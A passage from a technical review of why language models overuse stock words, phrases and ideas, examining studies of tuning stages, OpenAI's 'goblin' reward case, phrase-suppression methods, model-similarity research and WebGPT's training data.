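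Juzek and Ward first identified the words using two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2-3B model, a base model called Base and a tuned assistant called Instruct. They gave both versions the first half of each of 9,853 medical and scientific abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and had them write the rest. Each version wrote more than two million words.

"Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 in Instruct's. "Underscore", as a verb, rose from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base, and all but one of them more often than the human writers did in the real second halves. So comparing the two versions finds much the same words as comparing a chatbot with people.

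Each word then received a score based on its percentage increase:

score(w) = (1/1,000) × 100 × (f_I(w) − f_B(w)) / f_B(w)

Here f_I(w) and f_B(w) are the word's frequencies in Instruct's text and Base's text. A word that doubled in frequency scores 0.1, and "nuanced" scores about 8.3. A passage's score is the sum of its words' scores.

Dividing by the Base frequency makes the score unreliable for rare words. Base's rate of 0.6 per million for "nuanced" is one or two uses in all its text, so a few more by chance would have cut the word's score by more than half. "Radar" also ranked among the 20 largest increases, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct kept using the word when it continued them.

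For the rating experiment, Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords and Instruct write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They removed any that were too long or too short, and any containing one of 21 notorious words, such as "delve", that raters might have recognised as signs of AI writing. From the rest, they paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7, and their lengths were almost the same.

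The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and chose the abstract they preferred overall. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this difference as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats every rating as independent, even though about 213 people supplied all the ratings and each pair received about 135 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its reported z-score of 33.2 measures the distance from 0% and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The relevant comparison is with 50%, and the result is only about 1.5 standard errors from that, so an even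 split is still plausible on this analysis.

The pairs containing "nuanced" make the result harder to interpret. One use of the word adds more points than the average high-scoring abstract has in total, so these pairs had the largest differences in score. If raters liked whatever the score measures, their preference should have been strongest in these pairs. But they chose the version with "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the high-scoring version in the other pairs. Judging from these percentages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters noticed "nuanced" and were put off by it, as people now are by "delve", but they had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

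The two abstracts in a pair were also separate texts, so one could have been clearer or better organised for reasons unrelated to the scored words, even though they were similar in length and subject matter. A cleaner test would take a single abstract, replace only the favoured words with plain synonyms and ask people to choose between the versions.

The researchers excluded 46.8% of participants, mostly for failing checks that they were reading the text. That rate is normal for online experiments, but the exclusions could have affected the result in either direction. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters may treat impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality. If so, commercial raters who skim would show a stronger preference for such vocabulary than the careful readers kept in this sample.

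The comparison between Base and Instruct is also confounded, because Meta tuned Instruct on example answers as well as preferences, and trained it for safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the new vocabulary. But if the example answers were full of "nuanced" and "underscore", Instruct could have learned the words by imitation. Nobody can check this for Llama 3.2, because Meta did not release a version trained on the example answers but not yet on preferences.

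The experiment is still the most direct attempt to recreate the commercial rating process and test whether raters prefer certain words. Its results make it plausible that raters slightly prefer some overused words, but give some evidence against a preference for "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most.

### Which training stage is responsible

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone which training stage caused its repetition. In a 2022 LessWrong post, the pseudonymous author janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving nearly the same answers to open-ended questions, and blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback. Janus later added a correction and shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, because OpenAI had not trained that model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, partly on model-written answers that had received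 top marks from human raters. Ratings can therefore influence a model when they are used to select the examples it imitates, without any reward model or reinforcement learning.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had been through supervised fine-tuning with versions that had also been through reinforcement learning on human comparisons. One task was summarising Reddit posts, using the same data as Stiennon and colleagues, and the other was following general instructions.

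Kirk and colleagues measured variety in two ways. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 inputs and calculated how much the answers to the same input differed. They also pooled one answer to each of the 500 inputs and calculated how varied the pool was. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the variety of answers to the same input. It also reduced the variety of the pool on some measures, but by a smaller amount. The researchers infer that models trained with reinforcement learning tend to write in a particular style whatever the input.

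Of the two measures, the pooled one more closely reflects stock phrasing. The result is good evidence that optimising a reward based on human comparisons can make answers to different questions more alike. But the comparison started from models that had already had supervised fine-tuning, so it does not show how much variety that earlier stage had removed.

More recent studies can answer this, because some developers now publish their model after each training stage. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, tested four versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They expected supervised fine-tuning to narrow the answers toward a typical assistant style, and DPO to narrow them further because of raters' typicality bias. The last stage was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

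Their measure of variety runs ten answers to one question through a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, in sequence. If the answers are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. The score is C × aₙ, where aₙ is how unpredictable the last answer remains given the others, averaged over different orderings. C measures how plausible the answers are individually, which keeps random text from counting as variety.

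Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 versions of the newer Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. Two of the model's lines, Think and Instruct, went through the same sequence of training stages with different data. Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader set of sources. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and measured how much they differed in meaning.

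The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety. The two studies use different measures, so the figures are best compared across each row.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, AlpacaEval prompts | −32% | −9% | −1% | 58% |
| OLMo 2, NoveltyBench prompts | −23% | −12% | −2% | 63% |
| Olmo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
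| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in variety in every row. That stage uses no comparisons, so this is strong evidence against blaming ratings alone. DPO removed almost nothing from Think but nearly a quarter of the original variety from Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to Think having little variety left when DPO began.

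This may also explain why earlier studies reached different conclusions. According to Karouzos and colleagues, studies of stories had attributed the problem to DPO, studies of creative tasks to the reward step, and studies of reasoning to supervised fine-tuning. If the effect of each stage depends on how earlier stages changed the model, all of these findings could be correct for the models tested.

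Fine-tuning can also restore variety. The Instruct line started from Think's fine-tuned version, which had already become much less varied, and further fine-tuning on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. The final versions of the two lines had similarly low variety, so the broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than prevented it.

Six other versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average but were much less capable than Think, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems compared with Think's 93%. So reinforcement learning does not always cause severe narrowing. But the reward in these runs was not a model of human preferences, so the result doesn't show that the kind of training Kirk and colleagues studied avoids severe narrowing.

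Karouzos and colleagues did not vary the data and the stages independently. Think and Instruct differed in their fine-tuning data, their DPO data and their starting points, so the contrast between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences. A GPT model acting as judge made at least some of the Instruct comparisons. To isolate the effect of human raters, an experiment would need to train several copies of one fine-tuned model on the same questions and change only who made the comparisons.

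### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are bad. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, give the example of a question about what medicine to take for a cold. Llama 2's base model produced some sensible but sometimes incomplete advice, and a block of computer code listing drugs and doses. The tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, gave one long answer covering most of the useful suggestions.

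The researchers asked both versions 434 contested questions, such as whether talent can be inherited, and 50 open-ended ones. On the contested questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for Chat, on a scale where 1 means identical sets of words. Chat's answers were about 11 times as long, but length can't fully explain the rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote much shorter answers than Chat and still had a higher overlap, 0.45.

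Lake and colleagues then checked whether tuning had removed useful content. They had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of it Chat's answer covered. On the open-ended questions, the base answers that Chat left much of out were mostly unhelpful. On the contested questions, the base model usually argued for yes or no, while Chat more often presented both sides. The researchers conclude that tuning mainly filters out poor content and combines the rest into a single answer.

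They also showed that a base model can imitate its tuned version without further training. Given a few example answers and some hints about content, it wrote answers as similar to the tuned model's answers as those were to each other. This fits the formula for the optimum, which only reweights the starting model's answers.

Karouzos and colleagues found that how much of the lost variety came from removing wrong answers depends on the task. They measured variety again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained on a programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on maths problems and 83.4% on a test of following precise instructions.

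These findings do not establish whether the repeated wording is harmless. A model can cover all the useful content and still always present it as a numbered list with the same opening and closing lines. In the Olmo 3 experiments, answers to the same prompt became more alike in meaning after tuning, while the variety of word sequences stayed level or rose. On story prompts, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. However, the final stage of reinforcement learning made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks, although its rewards came from checkable tasks and not from human ratings.

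These scores describe answers to one question at a time. Among the studies of training stages, only Kirk and colleagues' pooled measure compares answers to different questions, and it gives an overall score without identifying which phrases recur. Khoriaty and colleagues have published ten answers to each of 300 prompts from all four versions of OLMo 2. Anyone could use these to test for repeated phrasing more directly, by counting how often the same opening appears across prompts after each stage. The answers stop after 100 tokens, so they leave out many closing lines.

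## Repeated wording observed in deployed models

People outside an AI company can count the phrases its chatbot repeats, but they rarely see the training records that would explain the repetition. The only public case of a developer tracing a verbal habit in its own models is OpenAI's April 2026 account of how its models came to talk about goblins.

### How "goblin" spread through ChatGPT

The inquiry began in November 2025, when users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff examined the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Neither figure worried them much at the time, since a word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and one "little goblin" in an answer is harmless.

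Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI staff found a pattern in ChatGPT's traffic. Users could choose a personality for the assistant, and one option, "Nerdy", came with hidden instructions to use language playfully and avoid self-seriousness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of the traffic. OpenAI reasons that the word would have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up an internet trend.

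The Nerdy instructions explain part of this, since a model told to be playful will probably use odd metaphors, but they don't explain why the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next. The researchers therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word.

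This is close to the comparison the theory calls for, because it holds the task fixed and checks whether a word goes with a higher score. But the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't show how large the advantage was, so nobody can use it in the formula for the optimum to calculate how far "goblin" should have spread. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful throughout, in which case their general tone could have raised the score.

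OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblins also appeared in answers without them. The researchers tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instructions started much lower. This is some of the best evidence that a rewarded phrase can spread to answers where it was not rewarded, an effect that the formula for the optimum leaves out.

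OpenAI also describes a loop that could have passed the habit from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If some high-scoring answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention them more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The researchers also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

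The loop makes it harder to tell which training stage is responsible for stock phrasing. Someone who tested GPT-5.5 before and after supervised fine-tuning might find that the goblins appeared only afterward and conclude that rewards played no part, even though a reward had helped put goblins in the fine-tuning examples. The experiments on Olmo 3 could miss a similar effect, because one line of that model learned from millions of solutions written by other models. OpenAI doesn't report training a model with only the goblin examples removed, so it isn't clear how much the loop added.

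### The fixes and the missing first step

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. One user quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* said the model kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins".

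As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to GPT-5.5's instructions in Codex. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, reprinted the line, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the line was in a file that OpenAI had posted publicly with the Codex software. Such an instruction suppresses the habit in one product but does not change the model. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line, for users who wanted the creature references back.

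OpenAI shows that the Nerdy reward favoured creatures and says that it gave those high rewards "unknowingly", but it doesn't say why the reward favoured them or whether the scores came from human raters, an AI judge or something else. If human raters preferred the goblin answers, this would be a case of a human preference spreading through training. If an AI judge scored them higher, the case would be more like that of the commercial models that chose flattering answers much more often than people did. As published, the case is strong evidence that a reward can spread a word, but it provides very little evidence about human ratings.

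The missing step also matters for the fixes. Filtering out "goblin" and "troll" only removes words that somebody has already noticed. If the cause was something general about how the reward scored playful writing, another reward built the same way could favour different words.

OpenAI's published counts end with GPT-5.5. There don't seem to be public counts for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, so it is unclear whether later models repeat the same phrases.

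### Phrases that many models share

Without access to the rewards, an outsider can compare a model's text with human text. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, did this for fiction. They gave models story prompts, mostly from Reddit, and calculated a ratio for each word or phrase:

ratio = frequency in the model's text / frequency in human text

Before counting phrases, the researchers removed very common words such as "a" and "above", so "voice barely above a whisper" became "voice barely whisper". They then listed each model's 120 most overused words and 40 most overused three-word phrases. Each word or phrase had to appear in responses to at least three prompts, which excluded most names and details specific to one story.

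The lists for 67 models overlapped heavily. "Flickered" was on all but one of them. These were the three-word phrases that the most models shared:

| Phrase, without common words | Models with it on their list (out of 67) |
|---|---|
| voice barely whisper | 46 |
| said voice low | 41 |
| air thick scent | 33 |
| took deep breath | 30 |
| smile playing lips | 29 |

The overlap in phrases is better evidence than the overlap in single words. Paech and colleagues compared phrases with human fiction from Reddit and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books, but they compared single words with wordfreq, a collection of word frequencies in general language. "Muttered", "grinned" and "nodded" rank high on the shared list, but they would also stand out in most human novels compared with ordinary prose. "Containment" and "addendum" rank high too. They sound like the vocabulary of a mock scientific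 report, which some of the prompts may have called for.

The largest ratios can also be unreliable. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text, but people almost never use the name, so this ratio has the same problem as Juzek and Ward's scores for rare words. Raw counts can be more informative. One Mistral model wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts, and it's unlikely that the prompts called for it.

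Lists from models in the same family were more alike than lists from different families. The comparison measures only finished models, so it doesn't show where the phrases came from. Models could share a phrase because they were trained on the same books, because raters favoured it, or because one model's output was used to train another. The comparison also covers only fiction. A phrase like "voice barely above a whisper" has little use in an explanation of a tax form, so a study of question answering would need its own prompts and human texts.

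### Suppressing the phrases

Forbidding the token that starts a phrase removes the phrase but also blocks other words. If a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", forbidding "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token. When Paech and colleagues applied this method to 8,000 patterns, Gemma's writing score fell from about 68 out of 100 to 28.

Their Antislop sampler waits until the model has written the whole unwanted phrase. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and lets the model choose again. With a strength setting *s* between 0 and 1, the new probability is

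new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At a strength of 0.2, the penalty divides a listed word's probability by 100. Suppose "tapestry" is on the list and a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. After "The art of", the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most probable word, "mural", 0.0005. The penalty cuts "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as probable, and the sampler excludes any word less than 10% as probable as the top word, so the model writes "tapestry" anyway. In a story unrelated to weaving, other words would usually be close enough in probability to replace it.

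At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering the writing score. However, it slows output because the model has to keep rewriting its text. In the researchers' stress tests, output slowed by 69% with 1,000 patterns on the list and by 96% with 8,000.

They therefore also trained the change into the model. Each training example stops just before an unwanted phrase would begin, for instance after "Once upon a time, Princess". Training lowers the score of the token that would start "Elara" and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", while keeping the scores of all other tokens nearly unchanged. It stops adjusting an alternative once its score is well above that of the unwanted token.

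With 2,000 patterns, the new method removed 92% of their occurrences from Gemma's stories and left the writing score about the same. DPO removed 82% and lowered the score by about five points. With 8,000 patterns, DPO also cut a measure of vocabulary variety to 74% of its original level, compared with 95% for the new method. So training a model to avoid particular stock phrases can reduce the variety of its vocabulary if the method is too imprecise. However, the writing scores came from GPT-5, and nobody has repeated the comparison with human readers.

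Removing one set of overused phrases may bring out another, so the software that Paech and colleagues released runs at least two rounds. After training, Gemma's list of overused phrases looked more like those of human authors than any other tested model's did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training targeted the same kinds of words and phrases that the comparison counts.

### Counting "not X, but Y"

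A list of fixed phrases won't catch a construction whose words keep changing, so Paech and colleagues used flexible text patterns to search for variants of "not X, but Y". They found that some models used the construction 6.3 times as often as people did. Boggia's results for Claude depend much more on the genre. Claude overused the construction in speeches but not in informal answers. In fiction, Claude's rate was 4.1 per 10,000 words and the human rate was 7.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The two studies used different models, detection rules and human writers, and Boggia's human fiction was by Arthur Conan Doyle.

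In speeches, larger Claude models seemed to use the construction more often. Haiku, the smallest, used it 15 times per 10,000 words, about as often as people did, while Sonnet and Opus used it 37 and 46 times. But the human speeches were by figures such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so some of the difference between the models and people may come from comparing a modern style with an old one.

Detection errors could change these results more than any of the factors above. Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector against passages that people had labelled by hand. Its flags were correct 82% of the time in model text but only 17% of the time in human text, because people often use "but" without correcting anything. Nobody has published the same check for the English detector. If its errors were similar, the true rates in question-and-answer writing would be about 1.1 for Claude and 1.4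 for people, which is a small difference. In speeches, the gap would grow from about twofold to about elevenfold. These figures are rough illustrations, but they suggest that the overuse in speeches is the more reliable of the two findings.

Boggia blames preference tuning and the large amount of advertising and motivational writing in training data from the web, where the construction is common. Boggia considers tuning probably decisive, reasoning that raters like answers that sound confident, but admits that this is an inference. It extends Juzek and Ward's work on single words to a whole construction, and the measurements include no base model, so they can't show what tuning changed.

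The pattern across genres also doesn't fit the explanation well. Chatbot raters mostly judge answers to questions, so if they had rewarded the construction wherever they saw it, overuse should be easiest to find in question-and-answer writing, but Claude doesn't overuse it there. Raters might favour it only in persuasive writing, or the habit might come mainly from the speeches and advertisements in the training text.

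The construction is fairly easy to reduce. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction cut its use by between half and nearly three-quarters. A small add-on to the model, trained on example texts, removed almost all of it, and Boggia could adjust a setting to bring the rate back up to the human level. Boggia recommends aiming for the human rate in each genre, since the construction is sometimes appropriate.

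### Do different models give the same answer?

Shared phrases raise the question of whether models also say similar things. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users and tested more than 70 models on a selection of them. Their paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the University of Washington's announcement of the award (Allen School, 2026), Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the researchers, warned that the similarity could lead to shared blind spots and correlated errors.

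The study measured similarity with an *embedding* model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* compares two lists, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues treated 0.8 as a sign of convergence. When they sampled one model repeatedly on one question, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

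The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" comes from asking 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The paper reported that the 1,250 answers formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 15 newer models and 12 topics, including time. One method of grouping the answers produced 22 to 41 clusters per topic, and two others produced 4 to 23. The number depended on the method, but no method produced just two. The original chart had shown the answers in two dimensions. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, so such a chart can make answers look more alike than they are.

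They then used a language model to label what each answer compared time to, a check that needs no embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. In data that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their own models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. An October 2026 revision of the original paper describes the weaver as a secondary cluster.

To summarise such a spread in one number, Schaeffer and colleagues used the *effective number*, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

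effective number = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

Here *p* is each metaphor's share of the total, and the sum runs over all metaphors. Two metaphors with equal shares give an effective number of exactly 2. Three with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give an entropy of about 0.64 and an effective number of about 1.9, even though one metaphor dominates. The effective number is therefore useful only alongside the largest share.

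The effective number of time metaphors in the newer models' answers was 6.2. This figure is high partly because 132 of the 750 answers listed several metaphors, each of which was counted separately. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85.1% compared time to a river.

The reanalysis corrects the description but confirms that the answers are heavily concentrated. When asked for a metaphor about time, these models usually compare it to a river. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics, so it poorly represents how models behave in general.

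If less common metaphors already appear occasionally, changing the prompt might make them more common without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective ones, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But more answers became impossible to classify, and the effective number of ideas showed no statistically significant rise. They also didn't test whether the metaphors were good.

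### How much similarity to expect

The more important disagreement is about the *null comparison*, the similarity to expect if models had not converged at all. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. This low baseline makes 0.8 look extraordinary, but it would also make any two sensible answers to one question look similar, because an answer about a fictional religion has almost nothing in common with one about oxygen in the atmosphere.

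Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, the similarity between answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. When a language model sorted answers by idea, the median similarity of such pairs was 0.70, and 20% passed the 0.8 threshold. When an algorithm grouped answers by their embeddings, the median was 0.72, and 32% passed. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs passed even with a setting meant to increase variety, which is still roughly two to three times the share expected under the stricter standard.

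The stricter standard may be too strict for studying wording. It is based on answers written by models, so if all the models share a style, that style raises the expected level of similarity and is not counted in the result. Two metaphors with different images can still have the same opening, rhythm and closing line. The researchers acknowledge that only human answers to the same questions could show how much of the similarity comes from the question and how much from the models.

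They also report that answers to different questions had an embedding similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. By this measure, a model's own style makes almost no difference. Yet Sun and colleagues' classifier nearly always identified which assistant had written a text. Embedding similarity mostly reflects the topic, so it can miss wording that recurs in answers on unrelated topics, such as cheese and salmon. The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind is therefore mainly about ideas, and neither side's figures provide much evidence about repeated wording across questions.

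Another of the original measurements had no null comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average. The number would be one if every model gave completely distinct answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were impossible to tell apart. Nobody knows what number to expect from 25 people or 25 independent models.

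People might also choose the river comparison, which goes back at least to Heraclitus, so a model that favours it could be reflecting human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and left them out.

### Comparing models with people

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a source of human answers in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and had 23 open-weight models answer every prompt 50 times. These were the average similarities between two answers to the same prompt:

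| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from one model are bound to resemble each other more than answers from different people do, and a person who answered one question 50 times would probably be repetitive too. Davey and colleagues defend comparing one model with different people on the grounds that many people consult the same model, whereas they normally hear from many different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and in that comparison the models' answers were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, the human answers were more alike.

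This is the best evidence so far that models are more uniform than people, but the models' answers were also much longer, averaging 2,337 characters compared with 585 for the people's. A long answer has room to cover most of the obvious points, which could make two long answers more similar than two short ones. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, the difference between one model and a group of people barely changed. They didn't run the same check on the fairer comparison between different models and different people.

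The researchers also measured wording directly, by calculating the overlap in four-character sequences between two answers. The overlap was 0.275 for two answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from two people. When they cut the answers to 500 characters, the figures were 0.268 and 0.130. So a model's repeated answers share about twice as much wording as different people's answers do, and their content is also more similar.

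The difference between models and people was larger in languages that a model handled well, judging by how accurately it translated English sentences into them. The amount of text in a language, the complexity of its word forms and how efficiently a model encodes it did not reliably predict the difference. Part of the link with skill could be spurious, because the smallest models sometimes wrote gibberish in languages they handled very poorly, and similarity measures rate gibberish as diverse. However, the link remained when the researchers excluded cases in which models often answered in the wrong language, so gibberish is unlikely to explain all of it.

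Models that are more skilled in a language may also have been tuned more heavily in it. Davey and colleagues speculate that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers because their developers had tuned them less heavily, but the researchers did not vary the tuning or the training data themselves. They present the link between skill and similarity only as an association. Their results make it unlikely that the similarity is limited to English.

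Jiang and colleagues also leave the cause open, listing training text, tuning and memorisation among the possibilities. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from six leading reward models. Agreement was weaker among answers that people rated about equally good. The researchers argue that reward models give such answers different scores when they should be nearly tied, and that training then pushes a model toward one of them for no good reason. If they are right, imperfect reward models could lead directly to repeated answers. However, correlations usually fall when the best and worst cases are left out, because only small differences remain to predict. Even a good reward model would probably have shown some decline, and the researchers did not train any models on these scores to see whether their answers narrowed.

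## What the training questions covered and left out

A reward model's scores are likely to be least reliable on kinds of questions that were rare in its training. Outsiders can check for these gaps only if the developer publishes the training questions, or at least the number of each type. One of the clearest records is for WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system, now long out of date, that searched the web and answered questions with quoted sources. *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, breaks down the system's training data by the source of the questions.

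### WebGPT's questions

Contractors answered questions with a simple text browser, in which they could search, open pages and quote passages, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these *demonstrations*. OpenAI then trained a reward model on raters' comparisons of answers. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum whose name stands for "Explain Like I'm Five".

| Source of the questions | Demonstrations | Share | Comparisons | Share |
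|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 5,711 | 92.0% | 21,068 | 97.8% |
| Requests to fact-check an answer | 67 | 1.1% | 185 | 0.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 143 | 2.3% | 134 | 0.6% |
| ARC (multiple-choice school science) | 126 | 2.0% | 161 | 0.7% |
| Written by people trying out the model | 162 | 2.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 6,209 | | 21,548 | |

The fact-checking requests were the closest to argument critique. Each one gave WebGPT an ELI5 question and another model's answer, and asked it to check every claim in that answer. Checking claims differs from judging an argument, because an argument can fail even if all its premises are true. For example, even if people with more books at home live longer, it doesn't follow that buying books will lengthen your life, since wealth could explain both. A fact-checker could confirm the premise without mentioning this problem.

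Some stages of training used even fewer fact-checking requests. The researchers trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. If they split the fact-checking comparisons in the same proportion, about 137 went into training. The questions for reinforcement learning were 90% ELI5 and 10% TriviaQA, with no fact-checking requests.

### Other reasons the data was uniform

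The researchers put "Explain:" before any ELI5 post that their rule did not count as a question, so "gravity" became "Explain: gravity". The rule counted a post as a question if it contained a question mark or any word from a long list, which included "is", "was" and "should". Most complete sentences contain one of those words, so the change probably affected bare topics more than posts that stated an argument, which would usually have kept their original wording.

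The design of the browser may have mattered more. WebGPT could write an answer only after quoting at least one web page, so it could not respond to an argument by reasoning alone. It could also label a question "controversial" and end the search without answering, which might have excluded some political and moral arguments.

Raters' detailed instructions gave top priority to whether an answer contained unsupported information. A claim counted as supported if it was common knowledge or a reliable source backed it up. These criteria are sensible for explanations but fit critiques less well. For example, a critique might object that wealth could explain both book ownership and long life, but it would have no obvious page to cite, so a strict rater might have marked the objection as unsupported.

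OpenAI also collected the data from only 56 contractors, five of whom provided about half of it. If those five shared a taste for a certain tone or layout, it would have strongly influenced the model.

Finally, raters recorded much more than the reward model used. They could mark how well a source supported each claim and compare the two answers on coherence and unsupported information, but training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equally good. Rejecting an answer for missing the point therefore had the same effect on training as rejecting it for bad citations. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, and its accuracy did not improve significantly. But they measured accuracy on data that was almost entirely ELI5, so the extra ratings might still have helped with rarer requests.

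### Results on unfamiliar questions

On ELI5 questions, raters preferred answers from the best version of WebGPT to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it began by saying that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues suspect that WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable sources on this test because the questions were unlike those in ELI5. In its summary of the project, OpenAI also lists unfamiliar types of questions as a remaining challenge.

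This is only moderate evidence of a coverage gap. TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately tricky, so WebGPT may have missed some because they were hard rather than unfamiliar. WebGPT also beat GPT-3 on these questions, so training on explanations seems to have helped with other kinds of questions, though not enough to match people.

The TriviaQA results show more clearly that both WebGPT's skill at finding facts and its habit of writing at length carried over to trivia. GPT-3 answered 58.7% of the questions correctly on its own, and 69.5% when it could read WebGPT's output. But WebGPT wrote long answers to questions that needed only a name or a date, so the researchers had to train a second model to extract the short answer. Demonstrators may have written long answers to the trivia questions too, in which case WebGPT was copying them.

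There is no separate result for fact-checking. If the researchers split the comparisons in proportion, they had only about 47 fact-checking pairs for evaluation, and accuracy measured on so few pairs would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

### How a gap could produce generic answers

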